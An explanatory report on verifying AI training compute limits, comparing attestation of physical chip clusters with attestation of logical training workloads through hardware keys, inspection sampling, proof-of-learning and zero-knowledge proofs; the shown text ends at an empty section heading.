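# Attesting AI training runs as logical workloads or as physical clusters

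## What is attestation, and what could the attested unit be?

In computing, attestation lets a device send a remote party signed evidence about its state, such as its hardware and the software it started with. A network operator can use it to keep compromised machines off a network. AI governance researchers have proposed using it, alongside inspections and other methods, to check how companies and states train AI models. A law or treaty might cap the computation used to train one model, or require developers to report every run above a certain size, and someone would then have to check whether the reports are true.

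Chips that can attest to their own identity and firmware are already on sale, but nobody has publicly described a working system that attests a whole frontier training run. Anyone who designs one has to decide early what the signed statement will describe. It could describe a physical cluster, meaning specific chips and the links between them, or a logical workload, meaning a specific model trained from a given starting point with a given amount of computation, wherever the work happened.

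### How a large training run works

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training sets those numbers. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in the output, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes the changes. Each repetition of this process with a new batch is a training step, and a large run has many steps.

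A large training run would take far too long on one chip. The NVIDIA H100, a common accelerator (a chip built for AI computation), performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure as a reference for measuring computing capacity. If the chips reach half of that peak in practice, a run of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of total training compute) needs about 56 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips working for almost four months.

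So developers spread each step over thousands of chips. In the simplest arrangement, each chip, or each group of chips if the model is too big for one, holds a copy of the weights and processes its own slice of the batch. The chips then combine their proposed changes over the network and all apply the result. This keeps the copies identical, so the chips train one set of weights however many take part. They normally combine changes at every step, which requires fast links, and this is why rules about clusters tend to mention link speed.

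The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume exactly where it left off. This full model state includes the weights, the optimizer's values (running averages of past changes, which steer the next ones), the position in the training data and the random seeds. When a chip fails, the operator replaces it, loads the last checkpoint and loses only the work done since. With suitable software, the operator can also copy the checkpoint to another building and resume there on a different number or type of chips. Most of the difficulty in choosing a unit to attest comes from this ability to move a run between chips.

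### Remote attestation, step by step

The standard vocabulary for attestation comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical specifications.

Attestation starts in the factory, where each device gets a private key that should never leave it and a matching public key. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key, vouching that the private key is inside a genuine device of a certain type. Everything later depends on that being true. Anyone who extracts the private key, or slips their own key into the factory process, can forge evidence.

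When the device powers on, it measures its software by hashing it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, a change of one bit gives an unrelated hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly construct two different files that share one. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then hashes the operating system's kernel before starting that. Each layer records the next one's hash before starting it, so a tampered layer can't erase its own record.

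The party that checks the device, called the verifier, then sends it a nonce, an unpredictable number used once. The device puts the nonce and its measurements into a report, which it signs with its private key. Because nobody could have known the nonce beforehand, the signature must be recent. The measurements may be much older, since the device can sign hashes it took at boot. For a training run that lasts months, a report therefore establishes when it was signed but leaves much unknown about the weeks between measurement and signing.

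Finally, the verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes that approved software should produce. For its own chips, NVIDIA signs the reference values and hosts them outside the customer's infrastructure, so that a customer with a compromised system can't secretly change them. Someone then has to act on the result. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, states that a verifier that only logs results where nobody checks them does nothing for security.

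NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in an attestation result for one of the company's accelerators. They include the hardware model, a unique identifier, driver and firmware versions, whether debugging is on, the nonce, the status of the certificates, and whether the measurements match the reference values. An optional field records which physical interfaces connect the chip to NVIDIA's switches. No field identifies an AI model, a dataset or a job, or records the number of operations performed. This fits NVIDIA's stated purpose for the service, which is to prove that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.

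A matching hash also proves only that the software is the expected version, not that this version is any good. Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash becomes meaningful only once someone ties it to something like an audit. An unexplained hash offers essentially no protection against a government that compels a cloud provider to install a doctored build.

Attestation can cover more than a single chip's firmware. The kernel can measure an application before starting it, which adds the application to the evidence. In principle the application could be a training program, but the program's hash doesn't identify a job, because a developer can start the same program ten times on ten different models. Several devices can also attest as one "composite device", in which a lead device collects the others' evidence and adds its own account of how they fit together. Birkholz and colleagues give the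 example of a large router made up of many separately attested modules. A training cluster would be a far larger composite device, and some of the parts exist. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers switches and network cards that produce their own attestations.

A developer can also use a hash, without special hardware, to pin down a checkpoint without showing it to anyone. The developer publishes the checkpoint's hash, which is called a commitment. (For short or guessable data, such as a settings file, the developer first mixes in a long random number so that outsiders can't test guesses against the hash.) Later, an inspector receives the checkpoint, hashes it and compares the two hashes. A match proves that the developer had fixed on that exact file by the time the hash was published. It doesn't prove that the file came from the training the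 developer described, because any file can be hashed, even one full of random numbers.

### The two units, and a case where they come apart

A physical unit is an attested set of identified chips and the links between them. Its record would contain the chips' signed reports and some evidence of how they connect, and it would stay the same when one job ended and another began.

A logical unit is an attested job, identified by its model state, checkpoints and accumulated compute, whatever hardware it runs on. Its record would be something like a series of commitments to checkpoints with a running total of FLOP. Moving the job to new chips would not change this record.

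A job is whatever a developer or a cloud scheduler declares as one piece of work, while a training run is all the computation that led to a given set of weights, however it was declared. The two often coincide, but a developer with something to hide has a reason to make them differ.

Suppose an operator has two clusters, A and B, each with 1,000 H100s running at half their peak speed. Each cluster performs about 8.5 × 10^23 operations in 20 days. The operator trains model J on cluster A for 20 days, then copies the checkpoint to cluster B and continues training there for another 20 days. Meanwhile, cluster A starts training an unrelated model, K.

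| | Days 1–20 | Days 21–40 | Cluster's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | J: 8.5 × 10^23 | K: 8.5 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Cluster B | idle | J: 8.5 × 10^23 | 8.5 × 10^23 |

Suppose a rule forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Model J's training run breaks the rule because it used 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, with each of the two clusters contributing 8.5 × 10^23. Model K's run complies. A verifier who has only the clusters' totals can't tell which model broke the rule, or whether either did, because three unrelated jobs of 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP each would produce the same totals without breaking it. An honest record of the jobs would show that J broke the rule. But that record alone gives the verifier no reason to believe that J and K were the only jobs, or that there is no third cluster, C.

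### Rules have counted both

Lawmakers and treaty drafters have not settled on either the workload or the cluster. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both. It required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports under two tests until the department defined better ones (Federal Register, 2023). The model test covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data). The cluster test covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

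The reporting duties also differed. Developers of powerful general models had to report their training activities, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety testing. Owners of clusters had to report that a cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. Owners had to report a reportable cluster even if they never trained anything on it, and developers had to report a large enough model wherever they trained it.

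The two thresholds are similar in scale. At 16-bit precision, the cluster test corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s, which would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days at half their peak speed. But a developer could cross one threshold without crossing the other. Five data centers, each with a fifth of that capacity, could train one model together. They would reach 10^26 operations in the same 23 days if the longer links between them did not slow training, and none of the five would meet the cluster test.

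The model test would still have covered that run for American developers. For foreign customers of US cloud companies, a different clause directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report large training runs. Under the order's interim definition, a run counted only if the model needed more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster that met the physical description. Read literally, that definition excluded the run spread over five data centers. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

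The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also limits both training runs and physical clusters, at far lower levels. The researchers want to halt progress toward superintelligence, and they describe their numbers as best guesses. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need prior approval and monitoring, and runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Further training of an already trained model would have its own ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. The draft treats this post-training as a separate run, whereas some laws add up compute over a model's life. Any set of chips with more capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. That capacity threshold is about one six-thousandth of the one in the executive order's cluster test.

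The draft's reporting requirements roughly outline the two records. For clusters, each country would keep a register of the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnects of its chips, and update it at least every 90 days. For a monitored training run, the country would hand over the code, the data and an estimate of total FLOP before the run starts, and checkpoints on request.

The draft's two definitions depend on each other. The 16-chip limit exists largely to support the compute limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a violator who stayed below the chip limit would need a long time to complete a large training run. In turn, the draft counts chips as one networked cluster if they share a location, if the links between machines add up to more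 than 25 Gbit/s, or if somebody has networked them "to perform workloads together". An inspector can check the first two conditions by looking at buildings and cables, but the third depends on what jobs the chips are running.

The drafters had a reason to cover more than a single building. In an earlier study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advised governments to track chips and their supply chain rather than search for secret data centers, partly because advances in distributed training will let many data centers act as one. They expect that under a ban on large runs, violators would deliberately spread the work over many sites, perhaps in groups of about 5,000 chips. If they are right, the executive order's "single datacenter" wording describes how developers train when large runs are allowed, and would be a poor definition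 for a treaty that bans them.

Neither unit has a finished technical basis. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists several relevant problems as open, including defining chip and cluster specifications for training, verifying compute workloads, and "proof of learning", which means evidence that a particular training process produced a particular set of weights.

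### What either record has to withstand

Four situations complicate any choice of unit. A developer may train one model at several sites at once. A cloud provider's scheduler may move a job to different hardware partway through, as happened with model J. The scheduler may also preempt a job, stopping it to give its chips to someone else and resuming it later, often on other chips. And a developer may declare one training run as several smaller jobs, each under the threshold. An honest operator might do any of the first three because of cost or capacity, so a scheme that treats them as suspicious will produce constant false alarms. Splitting a run can also be innocent, since developers routinely train in stages, but it is the obvious way to evade the threshold.

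In each situation, a verifier needs to check whether the record describes each declared job accurately and whether anything is missing. These checks require different evidence. If a developer reports jobs J and K with accurate checkpoints and totals but omits a third job, L, every statement in the record is true, and checking J and K will not reveal L. To find it, the verifier has to start from the chips and work out what they were doing in the hours that J and K don't explain. This approach, called compute accounting, works only for chips the verifier already knows about.

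## What does attesting a physical cluster prove?

Signed reports from a thousand chips prove that those chips exist and run approved firmware. Each report describes a single device, so the reports don't prove that the chips form one cluster or rule out additional chips. Enforcing a cap on training compute requires an upper bound on the compute used, so a verifier has to learn which chips belong to the cluster and that no other chip took part in its work.

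*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is hard to establish what is connected to a cluster's network. A server's main processor can detect its own chips and network cards but may have no information about the wider network. Network cards and switches only receive information about devices directly connected to them. Cluster-management software has most of the information, but the operator runs that software, and it is unclear whether anyone could secure it against easy tampering. One solution the paper proposes is to encrypt everything that leaves a chip and control who gets the keys. A chip without the right key would then be useless to the run, even if it were on the same network.

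### Forming a cluster by handing out keys

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of a three-part report on hardware for verifying AI development, work out how this might go. Each accelerator would get a "guarantee processor", an auditable component that checks agreed rules, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering. In their preferred design it sits on the accelerator's data path. The guarantee processors would form a cluster in seven steps:

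1. The operator declares a graph of which devices may send data to which, giving each device a unique ID. The links have a direction, so sending and replying need separate entries.
2. Each guarantee processor reads off the devices that it needs to send to.
3. It gets their public keys, either from an outside governance body that can approve or refuse the request, or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key, a secret that will encrypt everything its accelerator sends.
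5. It encrypts this session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends out the results.
6. Each recipient recovers the session key with its own private key. It can also check that the sender has approval.
7. The recipient loads the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming traffic.

Step 3 determines whether anyone outside learns about the cluster. With a local table, the chips would still exchange readable data only with declared partners, but no outsider would get a record. With the approval option, every device would send the governance body its list of recipients and any requested bandwidth or time limits. The body would reply with the public keys and a certificate of approval. Together, the requests would give the body a map of device IDs and permitted links, which Petrie and Aarne suggest it could require before any workload starts.

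These requests don't identify a model or a dataset, so the map of cluster A from the earlier example would look the same whether the chips were training model J or model K. The requests also don't count operations, though the same report has a separate design for logging FLOP. An entry on the map only means that two devices had permission to communicate, and either of them may have sat idle.

During training, chips often send the same data to many others, so the protocol has each sender use one session key for all its recipients. Anyone who breaks into one node gets the keys of every node that sends to it, and could read their traffic or forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders could occasionally sign a hash of their past traffic with their private keys, which would expose forgeries but not eavesdropping.

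O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could also smuggle averaged weight changes between two supposedly separate clusters. Each cluster can first average the changes proposed by its own chips, so only one combined set has to cross, and a violator wouldn't have to tamper with every chip. This seems to me the most serious problem for a scheme meant to show that a boundary is closed.

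Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to neighboring chips would take only about 3% of its computing power, and that dedicated hardware could do the work instead. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that if manufacturers built guarantee processors into new accelerators, those accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier development. Replacing network cards would be quicker, but a network card handles traffic between servers, and chips inside one server can use faster links that bypass it. The smallest unit the card could attest is therefore roughly a server.

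### What NVIDIA's hardware can attest together

The closest commercial technology is confidential computing, in which a processor runs a workload inside a protected environment that the machine's owner can't read or alter. NVIDIA first offered this for single GPUs and has since extended it to groups of GPUs.

| Platform | Largest documented group | Traffic on the fast links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
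| Hopper (HGX H100, H200) | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (HGX B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

According to NVIDIA, attestation on Hopper systems covers both the GPUs and the switches that connect them. But Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) state in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that data on these systems crosses NVLink, the links between GPUs, unencrypted. The Blackwell mode encrypts that data.

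Claims that multi-GPU support is missing were true of Blackwell until fairly recently. In August 2025, NVIDIA still listed the B200 for single-GPU use only. On the company's developer forum, a user later reported working systems with eight B200s in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* now lists encrypted groups of up to eight for both the B200 and the B300. NVIDIA describes a whole Vera Rubin rack as one "unified security domain", and NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that the platform's chips were in full production.

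Even a rack is small next to a frontier run. The 20,000-chip run described earlier would fill 278 racks of 72 chips, and the verifier would need a way to link the evidence from all of them. In a conference abstract, the NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) mention a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing but don't describe it. One difficulty they report is binding separate components into one trusted system to prevent relay and substitution attacks. In a relay attack, a machine forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine device somewhere else and passes back the valid answer. An operator could use this to make a rack appear to contain chips that are really in another building.

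NVIDIA also built these features to protect a customer's model and data from whoever hosts the machine, whereas a verifier has to worry about the customer. In the company's bare-metal option, AI labs operate and verify the environment themselves, which does little for an inspector who distrusts them. Nertney and Mandakolathur put sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, but a government that owns the data center has plenty of time to try them. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, but a run that lasts months needs it more often.

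Confidential mode also makes it harder to measure how much work a chip does, in addition to verifying its identity. H100s already contain counters for floating-point operations and link traffic, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses adapting them for governance. But NVIDIA disables its performance counters in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing.

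NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% when a B300 system ran a large language model with the protections on. That test covered only inference (running a finished model), so it doesn't show how much the protections would slow training.

### Fingerprints for chips without keys

Many rented GPUs, especially consumer cards, give the customer no access to signed attestation. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to identify such chips by timing them. The "topology" in the title is the layout inside one GPU, so the method does not show how GPUs connect to each other.

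A GPU contains many small processors at different distances from its memory. The customer runs a program that measures how long each processor takes to reach various memory locations, and the pattern of delays serves as a fingerprint. The program summarizes the timings and hashes the summary together with the code and settings. A verifier can check the resulting certificate without a GPU.

Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs. The typical delay on an RTX 5090 varied by only 0.09 clock cycles during six hours under full load. A classifier assigned all 358 delay patterns from two chips, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, to the right chip. Because these are different products, the test doesn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. The paper relies on earlier research for that.

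The timings also revealed the type of chip. The B200 consists of two dies in one package, and reaching memory across the join took 30 extra cycles, a pattern absent from the older V100. To check location, the researchers timed replies to internet probes at known positions. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply sets a maximum distance. The probes placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 decoy locations.

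This could help a customer catch a cloud provider that swaps in a cheaper chip. It would help an inspector much less, because a dishonest developer would be the one running the program, and the hashes, like any commitment, don't prove where the numbers came from. Alpay and Alpay themselves treat signed attestation as the stronger option wherever the hardware offers it.

### Pods that can't join a large run

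A verifier can also close the boundary with cables and cameras. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into pods of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow connection to everything outside. The pods could still answer users' queries, since text needs little bandwidth, but they would be close to useless for a shared training run, in which pods have to exchange updates for billions of weights.

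The worked example uses Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights. In ordinary training, a pod would send and receive about 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction. For inference, the same pod would need about 85 KB/s, roughly 1.5 million times less.

Developers can reduce the bandwidth that training needs. Scher and Thiergart assume that developers could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress each exchange 100-fold, which would lower the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart suggest a bandwidth limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s), just above what inference needs. At that speed, an exchange that should take about 10 minutes would take 18 hours.

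Splitting the model's layers between pods wouldn't help the violator either. Each pod would then pass on intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) instead of weight updates. Scher and Thiergart calculate that the limit would hold such a run to 12.5 tokens per second. Even with another 100-fold improvement, the run would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

The inspectors would never need to see code, data or weights. They would check the network equipment, watch it with cameras and make random visits. They would also have to rule out hidden radio links, perhaps by putting each pod in a metal cage that blocks signals, because a connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training.

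At the 1 Mb/s limit, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, for example once every 48 hours. A violator could use those openings to exchange updates between pods. At Llama's pace, though, each pod would take about 28,000 training steps between openings, while one of the distributed-training experiments they cite took 500 steps between exchanges. The openings therefore look tolerable for now, provided inspectors control how often they occur.

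A bigger worry is that training itself may change. If most of a run's compute went into generating training data with models, the pods could do that work separately and send out only text. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limits wouldn't prevent this.

### The capacity bound

Once the verifier knows which chips are inside a closed boundary, a simple calculation limits what they can have done. If a chip performs at most P operations per second, it performs at most P × T in T seconds. For N identical chips, the total compute C therefore satisfies

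C ≤ N × P × T.

Any training run done entirely on those chips during that time used some or all of these operations, so the bound applies to it too. If the chips differ or arrived on different dates, the verifier calculates P × T for each chip and adds the results.

P has to be the peak speed for the fastest number format that the rule counts. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit figure, and a verifier who doesn't know which format the developer used has to assume the faster one. The table gives the shortest time in which a closed group of H100s running at that speed could reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It also gives the shortest time to 10^25 FLOP, above which, as Ansari notes, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

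| H100s inside the boundary | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 128 (one pod) | 46 days | 15 months |
| 1,000 | 6 days | 58 days |
| 100,000 | 84 minutes | 14 hours |

For small groups of chips, the bound is strong evidence. If 16 H100s have been inside a closed boundary for six months, they can't have trained a model past 10^24 FLOP, and the verifier doesn't need to know anything about the software. For a pod of 128, the bound rules out a 10^25 FLOP run for over a year but a 10^24 run for only six weeks, so the right pod size depends on the threshold. For a frontier cluster, the bound is nearly worthless as proof of compliance because it exceeds either threshold within a day.

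The bound is also loose. Cluster A in the earlier example performed 8.5 × 10^23 operations in its first 20 days, but its bound for those days is 3.4 × 10^24, four times as much. A verifier who had only this bound couldn't rule out that the cluster had broken a 10^24 limit. Assuming a more realistic speed would give a lower number, but it would be an estimate, which a developer with unusually efficient software could exceed.

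Even a tight bound covers only work done inside the boundary during the attested period. Cluster B's bound leaves out the training that model J had already received on cluster A, and cluster B's physical record would look the same if its operator had started J from random weights. The record also doesn't show which job the chips ran, or whether they trained a model at all rather than serving users or simulating the weather.

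## How can a training run be identified by its model state?

The contents of the chips' memory in cluster A can distinguish model J from model K, which the cluster's physical record can't. Chips that train a model hold its current weights, which depend on all the training so far. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring scheme based on this fact. Each chip would occasionally log a hash of the weights in its memory, and the developer would later have to produce a training history that explains every hash.

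### Snapshots and transcripts

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, called a shard. At random moments, the chip's firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy the shard to storage that the developer controls, and hash it. The firmware would then keep the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts. The moments are random because a developer who could predict them could swap in innocent weights just before each one.

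The verifier can't learn anything about the model from a hash alone, so the developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings and random seeds, the training data in order, and periodic checkpoints. For each hash that an inspector finds, the developer has to supply the matching shard and a transcript that leads to it. It would be very hard to find a second plausible training history that ends in exactly the same shard, because a shard contains millions or billions of numbers. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can use it to work out how much compute the run used and what data went in, and can test the resulting model.

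The developer needs transcripts for small runs too, because a hash from a permitted small run looks just like a hash from a forbidden large one.

Attestation could show that a chip runs the logging firmware. But Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat attestation, so inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips. They would check each chip's serial number, read its logged hashes and look for signs of tampering.

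A chip that simulates the climate has no model weights to log, and Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish such work from training. Until someone finds one, some chips would need an exemption, and the scheme's guarantee would not cover them.

### How many chips do inspectors need to check?

The inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run and logged a hash during it. Shavit derives the number of chips, s, to inspect in each monitoring period:

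s ≥ (T_m / T) × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q), where q = H / (a × T × N) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)).

q is the probability that one randomly chosen chip provides the evidence. The values below are for a run of about 10^25 FLOP hidden among 100,000 H100s.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Compute threshold | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| a | Operations per chip per day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
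| N | Chips the developer owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Monitoring period | 30 days |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |

At full speed, 314 chips could perform H operations in a year, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.314% chance of being one of them. A chip that averages one snapshot every ten days has a 95% chance of logging at least one in 30 days. Multiplying these gives q = 0.298%. Inspectors need 771 inspections over the year, or about 63 every 30 days, to reduce the chance of missing every time to 10%.

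A developer gains little by changing the pace of a training run. If 3,800 chips did the same work in 30 days, inspectors would need 62 inspections that month. But the 90% chance of catching the year-long run accumulates over the full year, and the chance of catching it in any single month is about 17%.

The threshold has a much larger effect on the number of inspections. For the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the same formula gives about 7,600 inspections a year. Because developers could also pool their chips, Shavit considers treating the world's stock as one. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a 10^25 FLOP run would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

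These numbers depend on several assumptions:

- The run uses at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't incriminate anyone, because the developer could have stopped there. The example therefore covers runs of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP or more. To catch runs half that size, the verifier would have to halve H and inspect about twice as many chips.
- The chips run at their full speed. Real runs are slower and need more chips, which makes them easier to catch.
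- The verifier has a complete list of the developer's chips and picks from it at random.
- Inspectors notice any tampering with the logging.
- The verifier can recognize a false transcript.

I know of no method that fully justifies the last assumption.

### Checking a transcript

Shavit's transcripts borrow from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a method for resolving disputes over who trained a model. During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings, a list of the data used in each step, and hashes of that data. The developer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

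The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, the verifier uses a statistical test to check whether they fit the declared distribution. If training started from an existing model, the developer has to supply that model's proof, which may depend on an earlier model's proof. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust.

The verifier then loads the earlier of two neighboring checkpoints, repeats the k steps between them and compares the result with the later one. The two may differ by up to a tolerance, δ. To save work, the verifier repeats only the segments in which the weights changed most, since a forger who skipped part of the training would probably have to make up the difference with a few large changes.

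Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from finished weights to a plausible training history takes at least as much computation as training. But later work showed that cheaters could forge the records with little computation.

A treaty verifier also faces a harder problem than a court settling an ownership dispute. A thief has only the finished model and wants to avoid the cost of training, while a developer hiding a forbidden run has the real transcript to work from and might be willing to spend twice the cost of the run on a fake. Shavit defined a stricter standard for this case, "Proof-of-Training-Transcript", and left the search for a provably secure method to others. The verifier does have the advantage of being able to keep some tests secret, since the developer must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face.

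*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), the most direct successor, still repeats segments of the training run but adds tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. One test relies on a model's tendency to do slightly better on data it has just seen than on similar data it hasn't. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the batches that supposedly came just before it, the transcript is suspect. The protocol also fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, which gives a forger fewer choices.

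Reuel and colleagues list several weaknesses in the method. It can miss a small amount of harmful data, such as the examples needed to plant a backdoor. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training. The researchers tested it against individual attacks but not combinations. The developer also has to show the verifier the data, weights and code.

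To address the confidentiality problem, Shavit proposes a neutral cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The verifier would supply the hashes and the developer the files. The cluster would check the files against the hashes, rerun the chosen segments and report only a pass or a fail. Someone would have to build and guard such a cluster, perhaps one for every type of chip.

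### A zero-knowledge chain of weight states

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs, so it could remove the need to bring secret files to a shared machine. Researchers can already prove that a model produced a given output, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as substantially harder to prove because it is long, often random, and carries its state from one step to the next. One earlier estimate put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. Existing proof systems also work with exact whole numbers, so they prove a fixed-point approximation of the training instead of the rounded arithmetic that GPUs perform.

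*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design that avoids most of this overhead by proving only small random samples of the actual GPU arithmetic.

Before training, the developer publishes one commitment:

h = H( H(specification) ‖ R(data) ‖ R(W₀) ).

H is a hash function, ‖ means joining end to end, and W₀ is the set of starting weights. The specification describes a complete training step and stays secret. R is a Merkle root, which the developer computes by cutting the data into blocks, hashing each block, and then repeatedly hashing the hashes in pairs until one remains. The developer can later show that a block belongs to the data by revealing it with the hashes along its path to the root. For a billion blocks, that takes about 30 hashes.

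A commitment is only a statement of intent, so the developer next makes a "genesis proof". The auditor picks random positions in the committed data, and the developer trains for one step on the examples at those positions, starting from W₀. The developer then proves that the examples came from the right positions, that the step followed the specification, and that the resulting weights, W₁, are the first link in the public chain.

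During the rest of the run, the chips compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results per layer at every step, and the developer publishes these roots in a chain of hashes. Devices on the links between servers separately hash the traffic. Without this independent record, a developer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never took place.

The auditor can then challenge any step. In one version, the auditor fixes a secret random seed before training and reveals it only after the developer can no longer change the record. The seed determines which steps and numbers the developer has to prove. For each chosen step, the developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the step, and supplies the requested numbers as private inputs to the proof. The proof shows that these numbers match the published roots and that the arithmetic connecting them is correct.

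If at least 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, the chance that a sample of 4,605 misses every wrong one is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. If only 0.01% are wrong, that chance rises to 63%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the network record to catch some of these smaller changes, but they leave open how small a useful deviation could be.

A run's identity depends most on the link from each set of weights to the next. A step proof checks that the root of W_{t+1} follows from the root of W_t and the changes proposed in that step, using the declared optimizer. If every link holds, the final weights descend from W₀.

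But the auditor checks only some of the links. The paper's example budget is about 10,600 challenges for a run of 100,000 steps. Suppose a developer replaces the weights at step 50,000 with those of a different, secretly trained model. Only that link would be false. The budgeted challenges would touch at most about a tenth of the steps, and many would test something other than the weight update. An auditor who cares about lineage should therefore check a few weights across every link. The paper's overhead figures suggest that such small checks would add little work, though the developer would need to keep or recreate the weights from every step.

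The table gives the estimated overheads for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a training budget of $100 million.

| Component | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes optimized software |
| Storing the last 100 steps' weights (81 TB) | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
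| Producing the sampled proofs | About 0.33% | Estimate |

The total is roughly 2–10%. Proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, so the design depends on proving full steps only rarely.

These estimates apply only to dense pre-training, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. Mixture-of-experts models instead route each token to a few parts of the network. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, traffic between chips in the same server, or runs at several sites. It includes a running FLOP counter.

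Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. As of June 2026, they knew of no zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass (the part of a training step that computes how to change the weights) for a full language model in native GPU arithmetic. They call producing one their riskiest milestone, and failure would force a redesign. Other groups are working on related proofs, including the one in *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026).

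### Repeating a run can give different numbers

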